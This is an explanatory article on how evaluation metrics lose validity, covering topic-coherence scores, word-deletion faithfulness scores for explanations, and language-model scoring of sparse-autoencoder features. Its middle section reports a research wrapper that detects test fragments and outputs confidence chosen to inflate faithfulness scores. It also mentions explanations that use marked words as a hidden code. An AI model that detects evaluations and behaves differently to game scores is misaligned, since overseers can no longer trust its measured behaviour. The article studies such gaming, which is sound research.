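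A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic.

In another test, people read a document's title and first sentences and saw four topics. The model had given three of them a high probability for that document, and people had to pick the fourth.

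Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which also learns which topics tend to appear together, usually had the best held-out likelihood but did worst on the human tests. The word intrusion test may have been a little unfair to this model, which links related topics. As Chang and colleagues point out, an intruder from a closely related topic can fit in well.

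### Validating topic coherence

Word intrusion needs people, so researchers soon looked for an automatic substitute. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, name BLEU and ROUGE as inspirations. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential topic model, to find topics in news articles and books. Nine people then rated 237 of the topics from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful), and the researchers compared 15 ways of predicting the ratings. The most reliable was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

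PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the probability that word a occurs in a ten-word stretch of Wikipedia, and p(a, b) is the probability that a and b both occur in the same stretch. A topic's score was the mean or median over all 45 pairs of its top ten words. The rank correlation between these scores and the human ratings was 0.74 to 0.78. Single raters correlated with the other raters at 0.73 to 0.82, so the score matched human ratings about as well as a single rater did.

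Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, tested a normalized version, NPMI, which runs from −1 to 1:

NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / (−log p(a, b))

Suppose two words each occur in 1% of the stretches. If they are independent, they occur together in 0.01% of the stretches and NPMI is 0. If they occur together in 0.1%, NPMI is 0.33, and if they always occur together, it is 1.

Lau and colleagues collected new ratings of how coherent the topics from Chang's study were. Averaged over each model's topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for news, though each correlation came from only nine models. Agreement was lower for single topics, where an automatic version of the word intrusion test correlated with the human version at only about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 between two groups of people. Translation metrics also correlate better with human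 judgments at the system level than at the segment level.

### Neural topic models

NPMI became the standard score, and developers of topic models stopped asking people to judge the topics. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) examined forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All of them claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. The evidence for NPMI still came from older, non-neural models.

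This evidence also may not have carried over to neural topic models, because many of them use word vectors, which can contain much the same co-occurrence statistics that NPMI measures. Such a model could get a high NPMI without describing the documents any better, even if nobody had trained it on NPMI.

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. At least 15 crowd workers then judged each topic, either by word intrusion or on a three-point scale. The neural model D-VAE had by far the highest NPMI, with LDA second. People did better at word intrusion with D-VAE's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. The average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

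To estimate how often the score would mislead a developer, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as two models. Depending on the task and the data, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI corresponded to no real difference in the human scores. Even for the best alternative score, the figure was about a fifth. These are four of the *New York Times* topics on which NPMI and people disagreed most:

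| Some of the top words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, new_york, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

NPMI is high for rare words that nearly always occur together, such as the abbreviations in company earnings reports. It is lower for words that are clearly related but seldom occur within ten words of each other. People said they knew the words in more than 90% of cases for LDA but only 70% for D-VAE.

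The crowd workers' judgments were also imperfect. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, so a specialist might have found its topics clearer. The second topic in the table comes from property listings, a real type of article in the newspaper, yet few people could find the intruder. Even after the correction for unfamiliar words, however, NPMI exaggerated the differences between models.

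### How much validity did coherence scores lose?

NPMI's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.41 to 0.48 in 2021, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for PMI in 2010, using word counts from Wikipedia in both cases. The difference probably overstates the loss of validity. In 2010, Newman and colleagues deliberately chose collections that would produce topics of uneven quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues kept only the versions with the highest NPMI, which narrows the range of quality and favours topics that NPMI overrates.

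However, a narrower range can't easily explain the whole drop. If the topics had become too similar for anyone to rank, people should also have agreed less with each other. Yet in 2021 a single rater's scores still correlated at 0.75 with the average of the others, about as closely as in 2010. The larger number of raters may have raised that correlation a little by making the average less noisy. The rare words in neural topics probably account for part of the drop.

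All these tests used lists of words, but people who use topic models also read the documents. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test closer to that use. Annotators read 15 keywords and seven documents from a topic and wrote a label for it. They then judged how well each of seven more documents fitted the label, and ranked those seven. A topic counts as good if their judgments match the probabilities the model gave those documents. LDA did at least as well as two newer methods.

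NPMI did not predict which topics would do well on this test. Its Kendall's tau with the human results was between −0.18 and 0.01 on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. The test covered only 24 topics from each collection, and nobody had validated NPMI as a measure of how well a topic sorts documents. The result is therefore a reason not to use NPMI for this purpose, rather than evidence of a further decline since 2021.

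The ProxAnn team also gave the task to language models. The larger ones were roughly as good as a single human annotator, but no model was consistently best. When the researchers ranked topics by the judgments of fit alone, the model that agreed best with people on Wikipedia articles had a tau of 0.48 there but only 0.22 on the bills. This may be partly because the researchers had adjusted their prompts using Wikipedia data, but people also agreed with each other less about the bills. A model that can replace one annotator is also of limited use here, because disagreement among several people is one of the clearest signs of a bad topic.

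### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

People can't judge whether an explanation of a model's decision is true as they can judge whether a list of words makes sense. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Schuff, Adel and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022). Suppose a model has a faithful and plausible explanation, and someone replaces the model with another that reaches the same answer in a different way. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful. Someone who sees only the answer and the explanation can't notice the change, so human ratings can validate a score for plausibility but not one for faithfulness.

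Researchers have instead tested faithfulness by deleting words. This works for explanations that mark which words in a text led to the model's answer. The two best-known scores come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark:

Comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the marked words)

Sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(marked words only)

Here f is the model's confidence in its original answer. If the marked words really mattered, confidence should fall a lot without them, so higher comprehensiveness is better. Confidence should hardly fall if only those words remain, so lower sufficiency is better. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

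*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." Suppose a model calls the review positive with a confidence of 0.7, and the explanation marks "like" and "great". If confidence drops to 0.4 when these two words are removed, comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.3. If confidence drops to 0.65 when only these two words are kept, sufficiency is 0.05.

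### Searching for the best score

Researchers usually invent a method for finding the important words and then report its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts these scores doesn't search for the explanation that scores best. They compute the scores by removing or adding words one at a time, in order of importance, and averaging the results, so an explanation is a ranking of the words. A 19-word sentence, the average length in their data, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try.

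Their search builds the ranking from the top. It tries every word as the most important, keeps the 100 best options, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. This took about 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the network's answers on altered versions of the text. The comparison also included SHAP, which averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words, and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. The model being explained classified sentences from film reviews:

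| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Words removed before the answer changes | Answers changed by removing the top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% | 3.4% |

One objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that the search might find rankings that score well on the formula and on nothing else. Part of Zhou and Shah's reply is in the last two columns, which show measures the search was not optimizing. It came first on one and close to the best on the other. On a third measure, the correlation between a word's rank and the effect of removing it alone, the search scored 0.438 and LIME 0.527. A fourth was useless because random rankings did best on it. Zhou and Shah also shuffled the rankings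 slightly to check whether the high scores depended on a few lucky orderings. The search's scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but remained the best or close to it.

These measures can't fully answer the objection because they all assume that removing an important word should change the answer. They could share the faults of that assumption, as related translation metrics share faults. Zhou and Shah's other test is more independent. They gave reviews random labels, then planted words or sentences that matched the labels and trained models on the result. A model could do well only by using the planted text, so the researchers knew which words mattered.

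When single words such as "terrible" or "excellent" were planted, the search, LIME and occlusion all found every one. When only the positive reviews contained a planted sentence, the search found 92% of its words and LIME found 84%. When both positive and negative reviews contained one, the search found 67% and LIME 72%. SHAP beat the search in both tests in which common words such as "a" and "the" were swapped to match the label. The search was competitive in these tests, but it no longer had the clear lead it had on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Part of that lead therefore came from fitting the formula, though optimizing for it did not visibly harm the explanations.

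### Raising the score without a better explanation

Hsia and colleagues raised the same scores without improving the explanations. They trained a detector to recognize texts with the words marked as important removed and texts with only those words left, since neither looks like ordinary writing. They then built the detector into a wrapper around the model. For ordinary text, the wrapper returns the model's usual answer. When only the marked words remain, it returns a confidence of 1 in the original answer, and when they are missing, it returns a confidence of 0.

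The wrapped model gives the same answers and explanations as before on ordinary texts, but its comprehensiveness is much higher. These are the results for film reviews, with 10% of the words marked:

| How the marked words were chosen | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

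Randomly marked words score higher with the wrapper than LIME's choices do without it. Sufficiency improved less because it had less room to improve, as the original model's average confidence was already 86% when it was given only the marked words.

The wrapped model is a different model, and its confidence does collapse without the marked words, but only on fragments that nobody would normally enter. The scores measure a model's behavior on these fragments rather than on ordinary text, which is what users want to know about. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that deleting words can produce inputs unlike the training data, but they kept the practice because it is popular.

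EVAL-X, another set of scores, is meant to avoid this problem by giving the marked words to a separate model trained on texts with random gaps. It is also meant to catch systems that use the marked words as a code. For example, a system might mark a full stop whenever its answer is positive and a comma whenever it is negative, which gives a reader no information about the reasons for the answer. Hsia and colleagues found two simple codes that got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

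### Are these scores safe to optimize?

Zhou and Shah recommend optimizing explanations for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while Hsia and colleagues doubt that the scores can guide research at all. Their experiments are compatible because they changed different things. Zhou and Shah searched for explanations of a fixed model, so they could change only how the words were ranked. Hsia and colleagues changed the model itself and kept the explanations fixed, which gave them far more freedom. In translation, too, choosing among a system's existing outputs usually did less damage than training the system on the metric.

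Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore reasonable for comparing explanations of a single model if its developers never optimised for the scores. They are poor evidence that one model is more explainable than another, particularly if either developer had a reason to raise the scores. Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper deliberately, but training a model on these scores could produce similar behaviour unintentionally.

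Neither study shows that the scores measure faithfulness on ordinary models. The planted words come closest, but they only cover mechanisms simple enough to plant. Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by whether they help people do something useful, such as finding a model's hidden biases. People's own impressions are not enough to judge whether an explanation helps. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one decision aid but did significantly better with another.

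### Can a leaderboard wear out a score?

Schuff and colleagues argue that a valid explanation score can lose its validity once a leaderboard ranks systems by it. Researchers validate the score on the systems available at the time. Developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score, and eventually the original systems no longer represent those in the ranking, so the original validation no longer shows whether the score agrees with human judgment.

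Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines how much the answer and the chosen sentences each overlap with human annotations. They had 75 crowd workers judge ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, with five workers per system and 25 questions each. The workers rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and how usable the system was.

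Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The correlation with joint F1, calculated over a moving 12-month window, fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. The researchers had predicted this decline, but they had only ten real systems, so each window contains very few. With four systems, for example, reversing the order of a single pair changes Kendall's tau by 0.33. The study also can't show that competition on the leaderboard caused the decline, because newer systems may have been closer in quality.

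The artificial systems suggest another possible cause. One of them gave the human annotations as its answers and explanations, so its joint F1 was perfect, yet the workers rated seven of the ten real systems as more usable. The gaps were small, and each system had only five raters. But if users find other outputs more helpful than the annotations, a system can become less usable as its output gets closer to the annotations. ROUGE had the same problem once people preferred some systems' summaries to the references.

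Other researchers have borrowed translation metrics to score explanations written in ordinary language, again by comparing them with human-written ones. Schuff and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that checked such scores against human ratings. Kayser and colleagues tested ten metrics, including BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, on explanations of answers about images, and the best had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. Clinciu and colleagues tested eleven metrics on explanations of probability models, and the best reached a correlation of 0.39. In that study, people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82, so noisy ratings are unlikely to be the main reason for the metrics' poor results.

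## How well validated are today's scores for features inside language models?

Interpretability researchers write short descriptions of what single parts of a language model respond to. There can be millions of these descriptions, so a second language model usually scores them. These scores have been checked against human judgment only on a very small scale. Three studies from 2026 cover just 100 parts in total. Most known weaknesses of the scores were there from the start, so they are not losses of validity. But researchers have started to optimize for the scores, which could cause such losses.

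### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations. A single position in the list, roughly a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns the list into a much longer one in which nearly every number is zero. For activations x:

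h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in h is a feature, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x from the features. In the basic version, training minimizes:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one concept, such as round shapes, but the loss doesn't require this.

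### From a description to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic procedure at OpenAI and applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. GPT-4 read the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acted as a "simulator", using only the description to predict the neuron's activity at each token of the test texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

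Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of texts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also tested descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts.

In a causal version of the test, the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions as GPT-2 XL ran. A score of 1 means that the replacement did not change the model's output, and 0 means that it changed the output as much as fixing the neuron's activity at its average did. The causal test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

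Bills and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings, because a description might help GPT-4 make predictions in a way that people can't follow. People preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This is evidence that high-scoring descriptions are plausible, but evidence that they are faithful has to come from the neuron itself. Researchers can record exactly when a neuron is active, an advantage they lacked with highlighted words.

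Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features and added cheaper tests. They argued that a description should first of all distinguish texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, since fewer than 0.01% of texts activate a typical feature. These are the main tests:

| Test | What the scoring model reads | What it predicts |
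|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and a text | How active the feature is at each token |
| Detection | The description and whole texts | Which texts activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | The description and texts with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens activate the feature |

A description that names the right words but misses the context in which they matter can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

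SAEBench, a benchmark that combines many tests of SAEs, uses detection. A language model describes a feature from examples, then predicts which texts in a new list will activate the feature. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly.

### How much have people checked?

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini could replace people in the SAEBench procedure. For 30 features, three annotators read activating examples, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time on average, but the model's and annotators' scores for the features correlated at only 0.74.

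Each annotator made 450 predictions, so a match rate of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements. But features in these SAEs scored about 0.92 on average, and one answer changes a feature's score by 1/15, or about 0.067. A few disagreements can therefore reorder many features. Two annotators disagreed with GPT-5-mini 10 and 11 times, yet their correlations with it were 0.74 and 0.86.

The study supports using GPT-5-mini for single predictions more strongly than for ranking features. Ranking kinds of SAE is even harder, because the average scores of four kinds over five training runs ranged only from 0.930 to 0.931, with reported uncertainties between 0.005 and 0.012.

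Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether particular passages would activate them. Their averaged judgments correlated at 0.81 with the features' actual activity and were right for 27 of 30 passages. However, the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result shows that experts can use high-scoring descriptions, but not that people find low-scoring ones any worse.

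Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, validated a different kind of score, one for descriptions that connect what activates a feature with what the feature makes the model write. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and make "cute" more likely. An LLM judge scores from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the connection. Two interpretability researchers rated the descriptions of 40 features without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's scores, and 0.87 with each other.

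Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. When a second LLM judge scored the descriptions from the full 250-feature experiment, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the first judge's. The human ratings also measured plausibility, and the study did not validate detection, fuzzing or simulation.

The three studies together contain about 1,600 human predictions and ratings, while WMT25 alone has roughly 106,000 ratings. Human studies can also miss errors because of their design. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that most human evaluations of neuron descriptions check only whether a description fits the inputs that activate the neuron most. A description can pass that test even if the neuron stays inactive on many other inputs that fit the description.

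### Good scores without reading the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that get good autointerp scores without using the description, as an equivalent of WMT's sentinel metrics. Chen examined fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features, for 500 features of the small model GPT-2.

The software cut the activating examples out of longer texts in a way that put the most active token in the middle of 91.3% of them. In the inactive examples, it marked tokens that were almost never in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked therefore had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.979. The LLM scorers averaged 0.838, even though they had read the descriptions.

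Neuronpedia did not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the software had marked random tokens in the inactive examples, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the LLMs would no longer be statistically significant. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

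The older simulation data have a similar flaw. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 had no information about the order of the texts, so it could not have predicted activity this way. SAEBench avoids the problem with marks because it doesn't mark any tokens.

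The LLM scorers on Neuronpedia don't seem to have relied on the middle token. Only 16 examples per scorer could test this, because those are the ones the middle-token rule gets wrong. Each LLM got 14 or 15 of them right. It is less clear whether the LLMs used the number of marks.

Chen also tested whether the position of the active token changes which features score best. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, simulated 49 features on the stored texts and on ordinary web text cut at random points. Its average score was 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the web text, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The texts also differed in length and composition, so the drop may have other causes. Chen concluded that the test had not shown that the flaw changes how features rank, though with one scorer and 49 features it could have missed a partial reordering.

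Jev did use the descriptions. When Chen shuffled them among the features, Jev's score on ordinary text fell to 0.013. The main problem is therefore how to interpret the level of a score. On these examples, a simple rule that uses no description can beat a fuzzing accuracy of 0.84, so an accuracy that high doesn't by itself show that a description is good.

### Would the same feature get the same score again?

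*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measures the reliability of autointerp scores. The researchers scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means perfect reliability, and estimates near 0 can come out slightly negative. These are the results for Pythia-160M, the smaller of two models:

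| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The simulation ranking changed almost completely when the examples were redrawn at random, though the choice of examples shouldn't matter. For both simulation and detection, the top ten features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

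Low reliability limits validity, just as noise in human ratings does. A detection score with a reliability of 0.18 could correlate at most about 0.42 with even a perfect measure of how understandable each feature is.

Averaging scores over many features makes them steadier, as in translation. But researchers use these averages to compare kinds of SAE, and van der Ben and colleagues found that the kind of SAE affected scores less than the rest of the procedure did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the kind of SAE accounted for less than 7% of the variation, while the random choice of examples accounted for 59%. The largest share for the kind of SAE was 11%, for detection on the larger model, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. Which kind of SAE scored better also depended on the test. So when a paper reports a higher score for a new SAE than an earlier paper did for an old one,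 the difference may come from the procedure.

Scores can reasonably vary somewhat with the texts, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. But scores also changed between two general collections of web text. Chen's correlation of 0.73 between two sets of texts is much better. This suggests that reliability may depend heavily on the scoring model, the SAE and the number of examples.

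### Do high scores predict anything else?

Chen cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues that found SAEs get good autointerp scores even on language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words in its input. A feature can therefore respond reliably to one word, and a description of it can be accurate. A good score shows that someone can describe when the feature is active, but not that the feature reflects anything the model has learned.

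An accurate description of when a neuron is active doesn't show what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, tested the GPT-4 descriptions from Bills's study in two ways. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the inputs that mention the described concept. The other changed the neuron's activity to see whether it carried the concept through the model's computation. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal support. Descriptions of SAE features might do better, because neurons often respond to several things.

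In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu tested whether SAE features respond to everything they appear to represent. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, then counted how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth.

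To check the quality of the new texts, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, versus 83% of texts that did activate the feature. A feature that seems to represent harmful requests could therefore have an excellent score and still fail to activate on many of them.

Detection can easily miss this problem, because its inactive texts are usually random texts that don't fit the description. It also gives high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to watermelons, but its description says "fruit", and one random text in 200 mentions another fruit. The chance that at least one of ten random test texts mentions another fruit is about 5%, so the broad description will usually get a perfect score.

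In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better autointerp scores on SAEBench are more useful for steering (strengthening a feature to make a model write about a concept). They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, and an LLM judge rated the steered text for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. Kendall's tau between the autointerp and steering scores was 0.298, so the SAE with the better autointerp score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

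The relationship was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features, where tau was 0.54. In one of the less sparse groups, tau was −0.22. The relationship disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only features that strongly changed the model's predictions. Selecting such features may have narrowed the range of quality. Another, simpler reason for a weak relationship is that a feature can clearly affect what a model writes without a clear pattern in what activates it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model write words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6.

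Human labels can replace the written descriptions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for models that process images. They matched features to labels people had given to photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They then edited images to change one labeled trait at a time and checked whether the matching features responded.

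Both new measures fell clearly when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one. Three existing measures, none of them an autointerp score, did not reliably fall. The two new measures sometimes disagreed with each other. In photographs of everyday scenes, larger SAEs usually matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size most kinds of SAE responded less well to the edits. A feature can evidently match human labels because of something else in the pictures, such as the background.

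### Is any of this validity loss?

Most of these weaknesses did not come from optimizing for the scores, and they would matter even if nobody tried to raise a score. The flaws Chen found were already in the test data before any optimization, and van der Ben's results concern the random choices in an ordinary evaluation. The high scores for random models and the weak links with causal effects show the limits of what the scores measure, because Bills's comparison with human preferences never covered those two issues.

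Optimizing for these scores could further weaken their validity, and the first study already did so. Bills and colleagues looked for combinations of neurons that would be easier to explain by repeatedly writing a description and then adjusting the combination to raise the description's score. The average score on the mixed test texts reached 0.718 in one layer, compared with 0.147 for single neurons there. The higher score doesn't show whether the combinations are easier to understand, which is also the idea behind SAEs, or partly fit quirks of the simulator.

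Researchers also optimize the descriptions. According to OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 raised scores by proposing possible counterexamples and revising its descriptions based on how the neurons responded. Liu and colleagues built an agent that revises descriptions for up to ten rounds using three scores, and the share of features that passed on all three rose from 8% to 80%. The two researchers in their human study rated only the final descriptions, so the study is a useful check on optimized output but can't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

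In one of Liu's examples, a feature responded to words meaning "in the" in several languages, and the strongest responses listed were to "InThe" and "inthe". A description that mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" still got a perfect score for predicting the feature's activity. The test uses inputs that fit the description and nearby ones that don't, but the nearby inputs evidently didn't cover the other languages. An agent that revises descriptions to raise this score could therefore learn to make them too narrow.

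Training a model on the test data is riskier still, as Chen found with a small scoring model trained on Neuronpedia's stored texts. The model reached a simulation score of 0.526 on new features, but the same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, 83% as much. The version with descriptions scored only 0.193 on ordinary text. The LLM scorers had mostly judged correctly when the middle token was misleading, but a model trained on these data could learn such patterns directly. Paulo and colleagues suggest using autointerp scores to train the models that write descriptions, and those models could likewise learn to exploit a score's faults.

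Developers have even more freedom if they can change the model they are explaining. OpenAI reports that training models with different activation functions, the formulas that determine a neuron's output, also improved the scores. This may have made the neurons easier to understand. But Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness scores by changing a model without improving its explanations, so a higher score alone would not show that the neurons had become easier to understand.

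## What should an interpretability benchmark be validated against before release?

A bilingual person can judge whether a translation is right, but people's ratings of an explanation show only whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. Researchers have tried three other tests: how well people do a task after seeing the explanation, whether the explanation is right about a system whose workings they designed, and whether it helps with practical work such as auditing a model.

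### Human ratings

Human raters usually test a neuron's description against only the inputs that activate the neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this test measures recall, the share of activating inputs that the description fits, but not precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these:

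| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Careful raters could agree unanimously that "animal" fits every activating image, although the description is far too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested recall on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one label. They measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect and about 0 being chance. Recall scored 0.67, while the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activity and the presence of the described concept scored 0.88. Ratings of this kind are therefore weak evidence that a description is true, though they remain a direct way to find out whether people understand it.

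### Predicting what the model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped 1,150 online workers predict an image classifier's answers. The explanations were heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to the classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and the heat maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images came without heat maps because a map could reveal the answer.

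The usefulness score divides participants' accuracy by that of people who had learned without heat maps, so 1 means no help. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. These are the results for three of the six methods:

| Heat maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
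| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. With Grad-CAM, people predicted 82% of its answers, compared with 62% without heat maps. No method helped people predict answers for two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heat map can highlight a fox's ears but can't show that their shape matters.

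They also computed a standard faithfulness score, which is similar to comprehensiveness but removes pixels instead of words. The score did not predict which heat maps helped people, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

The prediction task is affordable, at about $50 per method and scenario, but its results are hard to interpret. Heat maps may fail to help because they are wrong, or right but too hard to use. A false explanation can also help. If every snowy photograph also had a grey sky, people who wrongly believed the classifier looked at the sky would predict its answers just as well. Usefulness also depends on the task, since Saliency was among the least useful methods for the huskies and among the most useful for the leaves.

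### Systems with known mechanisms

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they built the system it explains. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. A language model has to describe each function by running it on inputs of its choice, without reading the code. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Current models would probably do much better.

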